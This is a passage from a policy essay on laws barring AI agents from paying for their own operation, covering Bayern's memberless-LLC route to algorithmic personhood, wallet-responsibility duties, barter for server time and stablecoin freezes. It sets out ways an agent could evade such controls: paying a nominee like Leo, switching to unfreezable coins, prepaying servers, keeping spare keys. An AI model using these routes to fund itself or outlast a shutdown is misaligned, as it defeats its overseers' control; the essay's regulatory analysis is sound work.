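The LLC could then own property, sign contracts and open a bank account. State laws that deny AI systems legal personhood may not prevent this, since the company would be the owner.

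A model statute that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the founder can override this rule in the operating agreement, because it is not on the statute's list of rules that such an agreement cannot change. Only one state would have to accept his argument, since other states generally respect the law of the state where a company was formed.

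Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, replies that a company without members is no longer an LLC. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also expects courts to reject an arrangement so far from what legislators intended. Bayern answers that definitions should not override a statute's working rules, and that New York's statute lets an LLC exist for a time without members. But a court could accept a temporary gap in membership and still refuse a permanent one.

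In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki accepts that Bayern has shown how to give an algorithm legal personhood, but considers the result dangerous. Bayern quotes him as writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on the issue. His warning is a reason for legislators to change the law, but it does not settle what the law now permits.

Bayern's strongest point is that a founder could get much the same result without an empty company. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Or a founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 votes for any change, and pay 20 of the members to vote against everything. At most 980 would vote for a change, so the software would stay in charge. A founder could also give a false name. He said in Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that regulators would find such companies very hard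 to prevent, and that Vermont and Wyoming had passed laws that came close to protecting them.

Part (2) of the sample ban would apply however this dispute is resolved, because it depends on who controls the money, not on whether the company validly owns it. Finding someone to hold responsible would be much harder.

### A responsible person for every wallet

The usual tests for a beneficial owner fail for such a company. If it has 1,000 equal members, each holds 0.1%, far below the usual 25% threshold. The test of actual control identifies the software, which is not a human being. The last resort is to name a senior manager, but the company may not have one. In the United States, most companies no longer have to report their owners because the Treasury exempted them from the Corporate Transparency Act.

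Legislators could instead require a named person to accept responsibility for each wallet or account that pays for an agent's operation before the agent can spend from it. Nobody would have to work out who ultimately owns the money, and companies that sell computing power could refuse payment from any wallet without a named person. Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025) raises the possibility of similar "Know Your AI" rules, modelled on the checks that banks make on customers.

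This duty should also apply to wallets that spend less than $500 a week. Otherwise Maya's agents could use seven anonymous wallets, and nobody would know to add up their spending. Hobbyists would have to identify themselves to spend even very small sums, which is a real loss of privacy. The loss would be smaller if the company that checks a person's identity kept the name and gave sellers only a code. But each person would need the same code at every company, or nobody could calculate Maya's total. Anyone with access to the codes could then follow all her agents' spending.

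An agent could still pay Leo $50 to put his name on its wallet. The law should therefore require the responsible person to have a control that stops payments and that the agent cannot disable, and make that person liable for spending over the limit. As with company nominees, this liability would deter Leo more than someone abroad with no assets.

Automaton's creator is the obvious person to name, because the creator supplies a wallet address and has the right to inspect every change the agent makes to itself. But the creator's name is currently missing, since a wallet address does not supply it and Conway advertises servers that need "no human account setup".

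### Credits, services and bills that customers pay

An agent doesn't need money if it can get computing power another way. Suppose Maya's agent translates a hosting company's manuals in return for 900 hours on a server. At a dollar an hour, it has received $900 worth of computing power but no money. It could also earn model credits or gift cards, or ask Maya's customers to pay the hosting company directly.

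The sample ban mentions only "money", so it probably covers none of these. Drafters could write "money, credit or anything else of value" and count services at their normal price. A free trial would then count at its normal price, so legislators might want to exempt offers that are open to everyone. Drafters could also cover direct payments by customers by adding "or directs others to pay".

Barter is harder to detect than payment because no payment company is involved. But the hosting company knows it has supplied 900 hours of server time without sending a bill, and a duty to record who is responsible for each server would apply whatever the customer gave in return.

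### Freezing and seizing an agent's money

Cutting off an agent's access to money can have the same effect as shutting it down if the agent pays its own bills. This is easier with stablecoins than with other cryptocurrencies, because many issuers can freeze their tokens in a given wallet. FATF points out that an issuer can do so without knowing who holds the wallet, so a freeze could work even if nobody can find the agent's deployer.

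FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) explains that the GENIUS Act will require American issuers to be able to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy their stablecoins or prevent their transfer. Under the April proposal, issuers would need this ability even for wallets of people who are not their customers. An order would still need a legal basis, so a ban on self-funding would have to authorise such orders.

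A freeze does not affect money held in other forms. Bitcoin has no issuer, and some stablecoins, such as DAI, have no freeze function. FATF suggests that earlier freezes may push sanctioned Iranian groups towards DAI, and an agent could make the same switch. Stablecoins backed by ordinary currency made up 95% of the stablecoin market by value in October 2025, so freezes could probably cover most of the market. But an agent needs only one alternative that its suppliers accept. Prepayment also delays the effect of a freeze. An agent that has already bought $450 of server time at a dollar an hour can keep running for almost 19 days afterwards, unless the hosting company stops it.

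Where there is no issuer, the authorities would have to obtain the wallet's key. Bayern suggested in 2014 that a court could enforce a judgment against software by breaking into the system that runs it and taking its keys. He saw no reason why someone could not sue such software in its own right. The agent may have other copies of the key, though, so the authorities would need to move the money to a new wallet immediately.

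A mistaken freeze could leave Maya unable to give refunds, because her wallet holds her customers' payments, and could take her website offline. The IRS has seized lawful cash by relying on patterns of payments, with little chance for owners to respond. A short freeze with a prompt hearing would be a better first step than seizure. The order could also let Maya resume payments as soon as she identifies herself and approves the spending, since the ban requires only her approval.

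### Agents that shop on a budget

Many people will want agents to spend money for ordinary reasons. If an agent buys $600 of groceries a week for a large family, part (2) does not apply, because groceries don't keep the agent running. If the same wallet also pays $5 a week for model calls, the law should count only the $5. If it counted everything in a wallet that pays for any part of an agent's operation, the family would need approval because of the groceries.

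The distinction is less clear for agents that buy computing power as part of a job. A research agent might rent $2,000 of servers overnight to analyse medical images for its user, and might also run on those servers itself. Hosting companies can't easily separate the two uses, so drafters should probably count all the servers and let the user approve a budget beforehand.

Applying the limit to each deployer's total spending also affects businesses that run many small agents. A company with 50 agents that cost $40 a week each spends $2,000 a week and exceeds the limit, even though it may supervise each agent closely. Without an aggregation rule, none of the agents would need approval. One standing approval could cover them all if it named the accounts, set a maximum amount and expired after a few months. That would be a small burden for a company that already sets budgets.

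As with copies, drafters should state that a standing approval is enough. Otherwise a named person might have to approve every payment an agent receives, since an agent that sells translations, for example, gains control of a little more money with every sale. The payment company could enforce the approved budget.
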